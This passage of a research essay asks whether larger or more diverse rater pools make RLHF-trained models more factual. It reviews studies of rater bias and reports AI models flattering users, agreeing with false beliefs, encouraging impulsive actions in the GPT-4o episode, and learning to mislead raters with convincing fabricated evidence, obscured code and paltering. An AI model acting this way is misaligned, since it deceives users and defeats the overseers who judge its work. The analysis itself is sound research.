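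The researchers marked errors in 6 of 48 cautious texts, 12 of 59 ordinary ones and 14 of 57 assertive ones. With such small numbers, the rise from cautious to assertive could be chance. Chance cannot explain why raters found so few errors in the assertive texts, but the researchers' marks are also judgements, made by people who knew the hypothesis. The models are from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but the effect of tone on human readers is less likely to have changed.

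These raters were instructed to use Wikipedia or Google to look things up. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. This implies they typically spent less than three minutes reading both texts and looking for seven kinds of error in each, so they probably left most claims unchecked.

How the researchers combined the marks may also have hidden some errors that individual raters noticed. In the first experiment, they collected four marks per text and kept the most common one, averaging when there was a tie. They describe the second experiment as similar. If each of four raters independently spots an error 30% of the time, this rule records only 22% of such errors.

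A third group rated how assertive each text was, and these ratings correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Good answers may also strike people as assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't show that assertiveness raises scores. But telling the model to be cautious produced the lowest quality scores, and telling it to be assertive raised scores slightly, so tone probably has some effect of its own. The cautious outputs deserved some of their lower scores, since 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% with no instruction about tone.

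Raters' preference for confidence can change, however. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility, and may have ended up with a model that hedged too much. Not every impressive style misleads people about facts, either. Hosking and colleagues also varied the complexity of the language, and raters reported similar rates of factual error in simple and complex texts.

### Do correctness ratings show attention to facts?

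A dataset from NVIDIA, the chipmaker, seems to show that raters care a great deal about accuracy. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) recruited about 1,000 raters in the United States to score answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the final set of 21,362 answers, correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.943, up from 0.853 in an earlier version of the dataset. Verbosity and helpfulness correlated at only 0.06. The researchers explain these results by suggesting that newer models nearly always write coherently, so factual accuracy now matters more in separating good answers from bad ones.

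The halo effect is another possible explanation, because the same raters gave all five scores. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes the standard definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". Here, a rater who liked an answer would give it a high score for correctness without checking any of its facts.

The lower correlations for the other attributes do not rule out a halo. Longer or more complicated answers are not obviously better, so raters who like an answer have no reason to score it higher for length or complexity. Coherence scores correlated with helpfulness at 0.50, but they averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation for a halo to affect.

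The agreement figures allow a sharper test. Suppose that raters' mistakes about correctness had nothing to do with their mistakes about helpfulness. Random errors in the two scores would then weaken the correlation between them, so that

correlation ≤ √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't random error. The raters' final agreement was about 0.79 on both attributes (a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily). If we treat this as the reliability of one rater, an average of three raters has a reliability of 3 × 0.79/(1 + 2 × 0.79), or 0.92. The correlation could then be no higher than 0.92, and the actual figure is 0.943. The ceiling should really be lower still, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings of each answer that agreed most, which inflates the 0.79. Raters who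 misjudged an answer's correctness therefore probably tended to misjudge its helpfulness in the same direction.

A halo would produce that pattern, but so would a mistaken belief. Someone who wrongly thinks the Tay Bridge fell in 1878 would mark down the correct answer on both scales while paying close attention to the facts. Hosking and colleagues have better evidence of a halo. They showed raters some answers that a model had written for a different prompt, which made the answers irrelevant but no less likely to be true. The instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt, but raters still marked these answers as factually wrong more often.

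People can rate two qualities separately. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that human scores for the coherence of summaries and for their consistency with the source correlated at 0.315, while GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.979. Correctness and helpfulness are more closely related than coherence and consistency, so even careful raters' scores for them in HelpSteer2 would probably correlate more strongly than 0.315.

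Most plausibly, raters mark an answer down for errors they notice and otherwise score its correctness by their general impression. In any case, the 0.943 figure compares ratings with other ratings, and an answer that most raters wrongly believe would score well on both scales. The high agreement does not prevent this. Wang and colleagues excluded about half of all the ratings, partly by removing people who consistently disagreed with others, which could also exclude someone who knows a fact that the others have wrong.

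### Agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic when it seeks approval at the expense of the truth, for example by agreeing with a user that the Tay Bridge fell in 1878 even though it could have given the right year. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in 15,000 preference pairs that Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

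Sharma and colleagues then tested raters directly on 266 misconceptions. For each one, five people who could not use the internet compared an answer that agreed persuasively with the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those Claude 2 rated more likely to be true.

The researchers made this test severe by prompting a model to write persuasive falsehoods and selecting the best of 4,096 attempts. But the test was mild in another way, because the raters did not hold the misconception themselves, and people may be less impartial about their own beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and sycophantic models as less biased.

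The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic trained partly on human preferences, scored a persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction were true, so the explanation must account for most of the difference. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one remedy. By Condorcet's theorem, this should help only on misconceptions where most raters favour the truth.

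In newer work, the effect looks smaller. Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used language models to grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claims deserved agreement, across three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, paid raters imagined that they had written the prompts. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question and vote on answers from two anonymous models. Community Alignment has raters in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

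| Dataset | Preference for the more agreeable answer | Preference for wrongly agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

The first column shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The second shows the same difference for agreement with claims that called for correction. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. For example, on accurate factual claims, the first column's gap was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The three language models that the researchers tried as graders often disagreed about which answer was more agreeable (kappa between 0.29 and 0.41), but with each grader the gap was positive in every dataset and smallest in Community Alignment.

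National variety among raters is an unlikely explanation for Community Alignment's near-zero gap, because its American raters alone showed no general liking for agreement either. On balance, they preferred the less agreeable answer in nine of the sixteen categories with enough data. They did favour agreement by 10.1 points when the user's factual claim was false, although this figure rests on only 375 comparisons. The three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, which may account for the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative pools partly because the gap might suggest that varied raters resist flattery.

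Training can amplify a weak preference. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, ideal RLHF with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds by (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which preference data tilts the reward and the tilted reward then changes the model's behaviour.

Models trained with human feedback still differ widely in how often they wrongly agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models prompts that invited inappropriate agreement. When the user seemed hostile to correction, GPT-4o wrongly agreed 45% of the time and the later GPT-5.2 12%. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly agreed 44% of the time and Claude 4.6 Opus 0.1%. Developers can evidently train a model to resist this pressure, but the comparison can't show whether they did so through raters, written rules or some other part of training.

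### Citations and length

A citation should make a claim easier to check, but it can also persuade people who don't open it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes in spring 2025 on pairs of answers from models that could search the web. The site's users came from 136 countries. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, contradicted it or was unrelated.

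The researchers then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley–Terry model. The coefficient, which measures how much a difference in the number of citations changes the reward gap between two answers, was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage on the researchers' normalised scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57.2% for supporting citations and to 56.7% for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect.

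Users therefore seem to have rewarded citations about equally whether or not they supported the claim. With 11,650 users from so many countries, the quirks of a few people can't explain this result, and a larger or more international pool probably wouldn't remove the bias. But the study is correlational. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in ways the study didn't measure, and the votes recorded overall preference, not belief in the claims. Three experts who judged 100 of the pairs agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, so the votes were not random.

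Users were also slightly more likely to prefer answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly less likely to prefer those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles can be too broad for a specific question or too old for one about current events, which would give users a good reason to prefer other sources.

Longer answers also won more often, with a coefficient of 0.334. For simple factual questions, the coefficient was less than half that, at 0.156, which corresponds to a 54% chance of winning. A longer answer may well be better because it can include more of what the user needs, but it can also contain more false statements. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study also preferred longer texts, until they became repetitive.

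Raters do not all share this preference. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters judged eight systems on a task with emoji output. One rater's ranking of the systems correlated with output length at 0.95, while another's correlated at −0.26. Removing one rater changed the top-ranked system in two of the three cases. A larger panel would help when tastes differ this much, but not when most raters lean the same way, as they seem to with citations.

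### When training exploits what raters miss

In most of these studies, the models had not been trained to please the particular raters who judged their answers. Such training could make matters worse. If raters catch some kinds of error and miss others, a model can earn more reward by replacing errors they catch with errors they miss, without becoming more accurate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks for which they already had the correct answers. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of several thousand words by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience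 had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, and could run it on their own test inputs. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

For the question task, the researchers trained two models, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons, and the other from verdicts that people gave, without a time limit, on arguments about the same kind of passage. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that students relied on a few simple tests. Raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

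| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific verdicts | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The first row is the most relevant to pool size because its reward came from a very large, open crowd. But it doesn't show that a large crowd is worse than a small one. The task-specific verdicts led to a similar rise. A few gullible people can't explain the result, because 76% of the raters made more mistakes after the Chatbot Arena training than before.

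Wen and colleagues also examined how the wrong answers had changed. Before training, the model often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one option to defending the other. Afterwards, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that the students wrote. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) distinguishes invented claims from paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, and reports that paltering did more harm to people's decisions after RLHF than before it. A rater who checked each sentence for factual errors could still miss paltering.

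A control run supports the idea that the imperfect reward caused the problem. When the researchers rewarded only answers that were actually correct, correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code for these experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They discuss problems in all three settings, including the one that used Chatbot Arena votes. They corrected and repeated one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. Their criticism concerns how the models were trained, so the human verdicts still show that people under time pressure can accept many wrong answers. But we can't treat the rise from 46.7% to 70.2% as an estimate of the usual effect of ordinary RLHF.

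The two figures can still illustrate how such a rise would affect a majority vote. Suppose 11 raters judge each wrong answer independently. If each accepts it 46.7% of the time, one rater catches 53% of wrong answers and the majority catches 59%, so the panel is slightly better than one person. If each accepts it 70.2% of the time, one rater catches 30% and the majority only 8%. The panel would then be worse than one person, because training would have pushed each rater's accuracy on wrong answers below one half.

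Some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Suppose half of them fool 90% of raters and the other half fool 50%, so the average is still 70%. A majority vote of 11 raters would then catch almost none of the first half and 50% of the second, or about 25% overall. That is much better than the 8% it would catch if all wrong answers were equally convincing, but still worse than the 30% a single rater would catch.

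The programming task allows a rough estimate of how much the raters' mistakes overlapped. Their verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, but with actual correctness at only 0.49. If two raters' verdicts were related only through the truth, they would correlate at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The higher observed figure implies that their errors correlated at (0.63 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24), or about 0.51. By the formula for the effective number of raters, even an unlimited number of such raters would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

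This estimate comes from ten students judging the output of a small model with 7 billion parameters, and raters with more time or different skills might produce a different one. In the pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs, which may explain the overlap. A hundred similar students would probably run much the same tests and miss many of the same bugs.

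## Has a larger or more varied pool made a trained model more factual?

A literature search in December 2026 found no direct test of whether a larger or more varied pool of raters makes a model more factual. In such a test, researchers would train otherwise identical models on the same number of labels, change only the number or variety of people supplying them, and count the factual errors in the models' answers. Wen and colleagues came fairly close. They trained one reward model on labels from Chatbot Arena's open crowd and another on verdicts on the task itself, but the two sets of labels differed in far more than the number of raters.

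Comparing commercial models can't show whether a larger or more varied pool makes a model more factual, because developers rarely say who their raters were. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among raters, cites an analysis which found that the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions in which a tempting option breaks a constraint in the prompt, and recorded error rates of 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Nobody outside the companies can check whether any of that difference comes from the raters.

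The evidence so far is indirect. X could have run a partial test with its note-writing model, CN Grok, but it measured only whether raters approved of the notes. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of writing techniques is limited and say they are planning a forum for comparing such techniques directly.

### Four projects with very different pools

InstructGPT and three other well-known projects asked very different groups of people. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes chatbot conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited people around the world to talk to existing chatbots and score the replies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had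 proposed and voted on.

| Project | Pool | Variety | Outcome measured | What we can infer about factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Mostly English speakers in the US or Southeast Asia | Truthfulness, made-up information, preference | A model can improve with a small pool. There was no larger pool to compare. |
| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 volunteers | 35 languages, but mostly young men | General benchmarks | A large volunteer pool can supply usable training data. There was no smaller pool to compare. |
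| PRISM | 1,500 people | 75 countries | Participants' scores for 21 existing models | Nothing directly, because the project trained no model. |
| Public constitution | About 1,000 Americans | Broadly representative of US adults | Knowledge, mathematics, social bias, preference | Public input left knowledge scores about the same, but the public wrote rules and did not rate answers. |

The best evidence on truthfulness comes from InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* compares it with GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built from, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models tend to answer with popular misconceptions. InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from the text, InstructGPT made up information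 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The detailed results are more modest than this summary. The reported gains on TruthfulQA were small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the trained models tended to give true but uninformative answers, and GPT-3 did this less well.

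These figures also don't isolate the effect of preference labels. GPT-3 had received no post-training, so the comparison combines the effect of the human-written example answers with that of the later rankings. A chart in the same paper shows that an intermediate model, trained only on the example answers, made up information less often than the finished InstructGPT. The example answers could therefore account for the whole fall from 41%, and the rankings may have undone part of it. One possible reason is that OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training when its criteria conflicted. It asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

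OpenAI ran one experiment that bears on pool size, though it measured preference rather than factuality. It split its roughly 40 raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups (about 32 people), and tested whether the models could predict the choices of the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters they had learned from and 69.6% of choices by the held-out group. The gap should have been much larger if individual quirks had dominated the labels, so recruiting a few hundred more people of the same kind would probably have made little difference to these reward models.

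All five groups had passed the same screening test, so the experiment doesn't show what a more varied group would have added. OpenAI also hired a separate team without screening them, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. This eases the worry that the forty original raters had unusual tastes. But it doesn't solve the problem in the Tay Bridge pair, because a reward model that has learned to score confident answers higher will also correctly predict that new raters prefer them.

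The other projects mostly show that a large pool need not be varied and that a varied one need not be used for training. OpenAssistant's pool was several hundred times larger than InstructGPT's, and its volunteers contributed 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings. But in a survey of contributors, about 89% of respondents were men, and the median age was 26. PRISM's pool was smaller but drew on 75 countries, and its 8,011 conversations let researchers study how people's scores for the same models vary with who they are. The project collected and analysed those scores but did not train models on them, though its data could be used to train models on narrower and broader samples.

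The public constitution is the only one of the four with a matched comparison. Anthropic had already been training models on principles its staff had chosen. The model criticises and revises its answers using these principles, and a model's judgements based on them replace many of the human labels. For the new version, about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into principles, including one about providing balanced and objective information, and trained a second model in the same way. The two models performed equivalently on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to medicine, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

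We should expect this result if principles affect how a model uses its knowledge but add no new facts. A model can't learn the date a bridge fell from a rule in favour of objective information. MMLU is also not a good test for the errors that raters could most plausibly influence, such as a confident false date in a long answer, because the model must choose one of four options and gets no credit for admitting doubt. About a thousand people agreed on the rules but didn't judge individual answers, so we learn more from the comparison about public input than about larger pools of raters.

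### The closest controlled study

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the missing one, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person read five prompts with a model's answers and scored every answer from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 different answers had an average of 3.1 raters each. All the prompts were about gender, and the answers came from a model with no safety filtering, so many were offensive.

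The researchers then used these ratings to tune seven openly available models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly by DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness. On a sample of 50 answers, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time.

One experiment trained models on ratings from different groups of people, using the same number of ratings for each group in a comparison. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. In each comparison, the stricter group's ratings produced the better score, so stricter raters seem to improve a model more on the quality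 they rate. Women were more likely than men to call an answer toxic, while liberal and White participants were less likely than conservative and Black participants, respectively, to call one emotionally aware.

These effects were limited to the quality that people had rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings didn't measurably change emotional awareness, and training on liberals' or White participants' ratings of emotional awareness didn't measurably change toxicity. Nobody in this study rated factual accuracy, but if the pattern holds for other qualities, a more varied pool will affect factual accuracy only when its members rate it.

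The researchers compared one group with another, but they also never compared a mixed pool with a uniform pool of the same size. Their results show that it matters who the raters are, but not whether a mixed pool does better than the best single group in it, even for toxicity.

### Were the training sets the same size?

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues took everyone's toxicity ratings and dealt with disagreement in five ways. They kept every rating, averaged each answer's ratings and rounded the result, took the majority label, picked one rater at random, or kept only the answers on which all raters agreed. Toxicity fell most when they kept every rating and least when they required all raters to agree. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that inclusive methods make models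 safer.

But the five training sets differed in size. The researchers say that full consensus results in fewer examples but don't give counts. We can estimate from their other figures how many labels each method could have used. The total number of toxicity ratings was 5,475. Averaging, majority voting and random choice each reduce an answer's ratings to one label, so each yields at most 1,761 labels. Raters gave different scores to about 85% of answers, which leaves around 260 for consensus.

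| Method | Labels available | Change in toxicity | Average change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 | +0.1 points |
| Average and round | up to 1,761 | −0.229 | −0.3 points |
| Majority label | up to 1,761 | −0.158 | −1.0 points |
| One random rater | up to 1,761 | −0.146 | −0.6 points |
| Full consensus | about 260 | −0.039 | −1.1 points |

The number of DPO training pairs may differ from the number of labels, because each pair needs a higher-rated and a lower-rated answer. The largest set was probably still about 20 times the size of the smallest. Much of the weakness of full consensus could come from having little training data, and some of the advantage of keeping every rating could come from having three times as many labels as majority voting.

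Averaging is therefore the most informative row, because it started from no more labels than majority voting yet did nearly as well as keeping everything. This supports the researchers' view that majority voting discards useful information. Suppose three people score an answer's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5. The majority label of 2 hides the objection, while the average of 3 partly reflects it. One person's strong reaction to toxicity may well point to a real harm that the other two missed, but a lone objection on a question of fact is useful only if the objector knows the answer.

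The rows for majority labels and for one random rater show almost the same result (−0.158 and −0.146), although a majority label drew on about three people per answer. This is partly because three raters choosing among five scores often all differ, and the researchers broke such ties at random, which gives the same result as picking one rater. So this is a weak test of majority voting, and it doesn't show what eleven raters choosing between two answers would have achieved.

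Ali and colleagues also gave each tuned model 1,000 MMLU questions, the study's closest measure of factual accuracy. The last column of the table averages the changes for the seven models. On average, the methods that keep more of the ratings also preserve more knowledge, but the evidence for this pattern is weak. Keeping every rating beat majority voting in only four of the seven models, and most of the average difference came from one model, Qwen3-14B, which scored 59.4% with every rating and 53.3% with majority labels. Two of the models scored about 24% before tuning, no better than guessing among four options. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so gaps of about a point are weak evidence of a real difference.

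Models trained on different groups' ratings did not clearly differ in knowledge either. Averaged over the seven models, MMLU accuracy was 0.8 points higher with women's ratings than with men's, 0.1 points higher with conservatives' than with liberals', and 0.2 points higher with Black participants' than with White participants'. The researchers warn that MMLU is unrelated to what they trained the models to do. Its results do not show whether asking raters to look for factual errors would change how many the models make.

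### When only the number of raters changes

Very few training experiments have deliberately varied the number of raters. *iREPO* (2024), which introduces a method for tuning a model on preferences, did so, but its raters were language models. The researchers had groups of 5, 9, 15 and 21 raters judge the same set of answers, then trained a model on each group's verdicts. The number of raters had minimal effect, though nine raters gave slightly better results than the other group sizes. The paper suggests that a moderate number is enough to capture a broad range of perspectives.

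Shared errors would explain the result just as well. If the errors of any two AI raters correlate at 0.5, the formula for the effective number of raters makes five raters equivalent to 1.67 independent ones and 21 equivalent to 1.91, so the 16 extra raters add only about a quarter of an independent rater. The study didn't measure this correlation or test factual accuracy, and human raters' errors may be less correlated. It does show that using more raters per item can make little difference to a training run, even when the total number of judgements also rises.

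*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' content moderation decisions with those of raters from different regions. The models' judgements were systematically distant from those of raters from sub-Saharan Africa, even though these raters formed the largest group, with 169 people. The paper concludes that simply adding raters is not enough to bring models into line with different groups, and suggests that the bias may come from pretraining. However, the study tested existing models that had not been trained on its ratings, so the size of a group in its dataset can hardly have influenced them. The suggestion about pretraining is plausible, but testing it would require training models on pools with different numbers of African raters.

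### Feedback from ChatGPT's users

OpenAI has the largest pool in any of these cases. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

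OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including newer data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

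This can happen even if nothing is wrong with the buttons. Suppose the primary reward scores a polite correction 0.5 above a flattering error, while the thumbs reward scores the error 0.3 above the correction. If the thumbs make up a fifth of the combined reward, the correction's lead shrinks to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.34. Under the formula for ideal RLHF training with β = 0.1, the original lead multiplies the odds of the correction by about 148, and the reduced lead by only 30. Adding more users would make the estimate of the 0.3 more precise but would not shrink it.

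*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, from every culture and context. Only some users press the feedback buttons, and they may not be typical. Still, they must have been a far larger and more international pool than any set of paid raters, and this didn't protect the model against a shared preference for agreement.

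The episode is a poor experiment, since OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs ratings. It also did not report whether the updated model made more factual errors. OpenAI did report that its automatic evaluations looked good and that users in a trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

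A more controlled experiment, reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an investigation of Chatbot Arena's rankings, points in a similar direction. Researchers fine-tuned a model under a fixed training budget, raising the share of data from Chatbot Arena from 0 to 30% and then 70%. The model's score on ArenaHard, an automatic test whose results closely track the site's rankings, rose by an estimated 112% in relative terms, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Data from a huge public crowd thus helped the model mainly with the kinds of request that crowd makes. The researchers trained the model on examples rather than people's votes, so the gain probably owes more to familiar kinds of prompt than to the crowd's judgement.

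### The argument that pluralism improves knowledge

None of these results supports a general gain in accuracy from varied raters, but some philosophers have given reasons to expect one. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that diversity among raters has ethical advantages and also helps people find out what is true. They draw on work about how communities produce knowledge, especially by Helen Longino, Paul Feyerabend and Sandra Harding.

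They begin from the fact that knowledge is spread across people. A company that wants to know its weaknesses will learn more by asking staff at every level than by asking only its top managers, because no one sees the whole organisation. People with contrasting viewpoints also expose each other's blind spots. During the Covid pandemic, social scientists and managers of retirement homes pointed out assumptions that medical experts had not questioned. Finally, social position affects what people notice. Primatologists long explained social hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males, and recognised the active role of females only when more women entered the field.

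One objection is that a wider range of political and moral outlooks lets values into what ought to be a search for truth, which might make the verdict fairer without making it more accurate, or might even distort it. González Barman and colleagues follow the philosopher Heather Douglas in replying that values can't be kept out entirely, because someone always has to decide how much evidence is enough when mistakes have consequences. On this view, objectivity can come from open discussion in a diverse community, where people have to answer criticism from others who don't share their assumptions.

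*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes that ratings can serve, which helps to separate the epistemic argument from the ethical one. If raters extend the designers' judgement, it doesn't matter whether they represent the public. If they have authority over how the model should behave, representation is a matter of fairness. If their ratings are evidence about something the designers don't know, the pool needs a wide enough range of people to detect it, but it doesn't need to match their proportions in the population. Factual accuracy falls under the third case. A pool that mirrors the population would be the wrong target, because people who know about the history of Scottish bridges, for example, are rare, and a developer would want many more of them than their share of the population.

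The argument from distributed knowledge is sound but limited, because ordinary preference training makes poor use of what raters know. Suppose one person in twenty knows when the Tay Bridge fell. A pool of 40 then contains two such people, and a pool of 4,000 contains 200. If each pair of answers goes to one randomly chosen rater, a pair about the bridge has a 5% chance of reaching someone who knows, whichever pool is used. With eleven raters per pair, the chance that at least one knows rises to 43%, but in a majority vote that person will usually lose to the raters who preferred the confident answer. In the company example, by contrast, someone collects the reports from each level and asks each person about the part they know.

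González Barman and colleagues mention a result that fits this diagnosis. In work by Yamagata and colleagues, a learning system did better with feedback from trainers of varying skill when it used a Bayesian method that accounted for their reliability. Variety was useful there because the system could learn which trainers were reliable.

The argument about blind spots depends even more on open discussion, which is supposed to produce objectivity and which preference training leaves out. However diverse the pool is, raters normally compare answers alone. They don't see each other's reasons or have to reply to objections, and the reward model receives only their choices. Diversity could still cancel errors that lean in opposite directions, but not errors that all the groups share, and a dislike of "I don't know" may well be one of these. González Barman and colleagues suggest that models make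 things up partly because raters would mark down an admission of ignorance, and in Hosking and colleagues' study, refusals did lower scores the most.

Ali and colleagues' ratings support the argument about social position for toxicity and emotional awareness, since gender, politics and ethnicity affected how people perceived both. These characteristics had no significant effect on ratings of helpfulness, the only rated quality that comes close to measuring whether an answer is good. Social position surely matters for judging some factual topics, though not the date of a bridge collapse. People who have lived under a particular law or with a particular illness will recognise errors about it that others miss.

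### What happens when raters can object

X has since built a process closer to the one the philosophers describe. In Collaborative Notes, launched in February 2026, Grok drafts a note for a flagged post, and people rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. Grok then decides whether to revise it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes that had appeared by early May, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions, in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*.

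Factual corrections and added context were among the suggestions Grok was most likely to adopt. It rarely adopted subjective judgements about whether a post deserved a note. Across 285 revisions that incorporated at least one suggestion and had helpfulness scores before and after, scores rose most when someone had challenged the draft's main claim, particularly if that person was one of the more active contributors. The analysis controlled for the draft's starting score and the number of suggestions, so the kind of objection seems to matter independently of how many people objected.

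This is the best support here for the argument about blind spots, because one person's criticism visibly changed what the model wrote. But as in the other studies of Community Notes, the researchers measured helpfulness and didn't check the facts in each version. The revisions were also not a random sample, because Grok chose which suggestions to accept and may have accepted those that were most obviously right.

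The process also did not train Grok. A correction improved one note, but the model could repeat the mistake on the next post. Preserving the objection in the training data would require a richer label than a choice between two answers.

Collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes by people alone or by AI alone, and De and colleagues identify a shortage of participants as a main obstacle. Part of the difference may come from the posts, since most collaborative notes were on posts that had no other kind of note. But a system that relies on someone raising the right objection needs enough people looking at each draft to include that person. This depends on the number of raters per item and on how X directs their attention, so enlarging the overall pool would help only if some of the new people looked at the drafts that contained errors.

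## Do expertise, time and checking tools help more than numbers?

A developer who wants raters to catch errors can show each answer to more people and hope that one of them knows the subject. The developer could instead spend the same money on people with relevant training, longer checks, or tools that look up facts. Choosing between these requires knowing how accurate raters are with each option, and agreement among raters is a poor guide to their accuracy.

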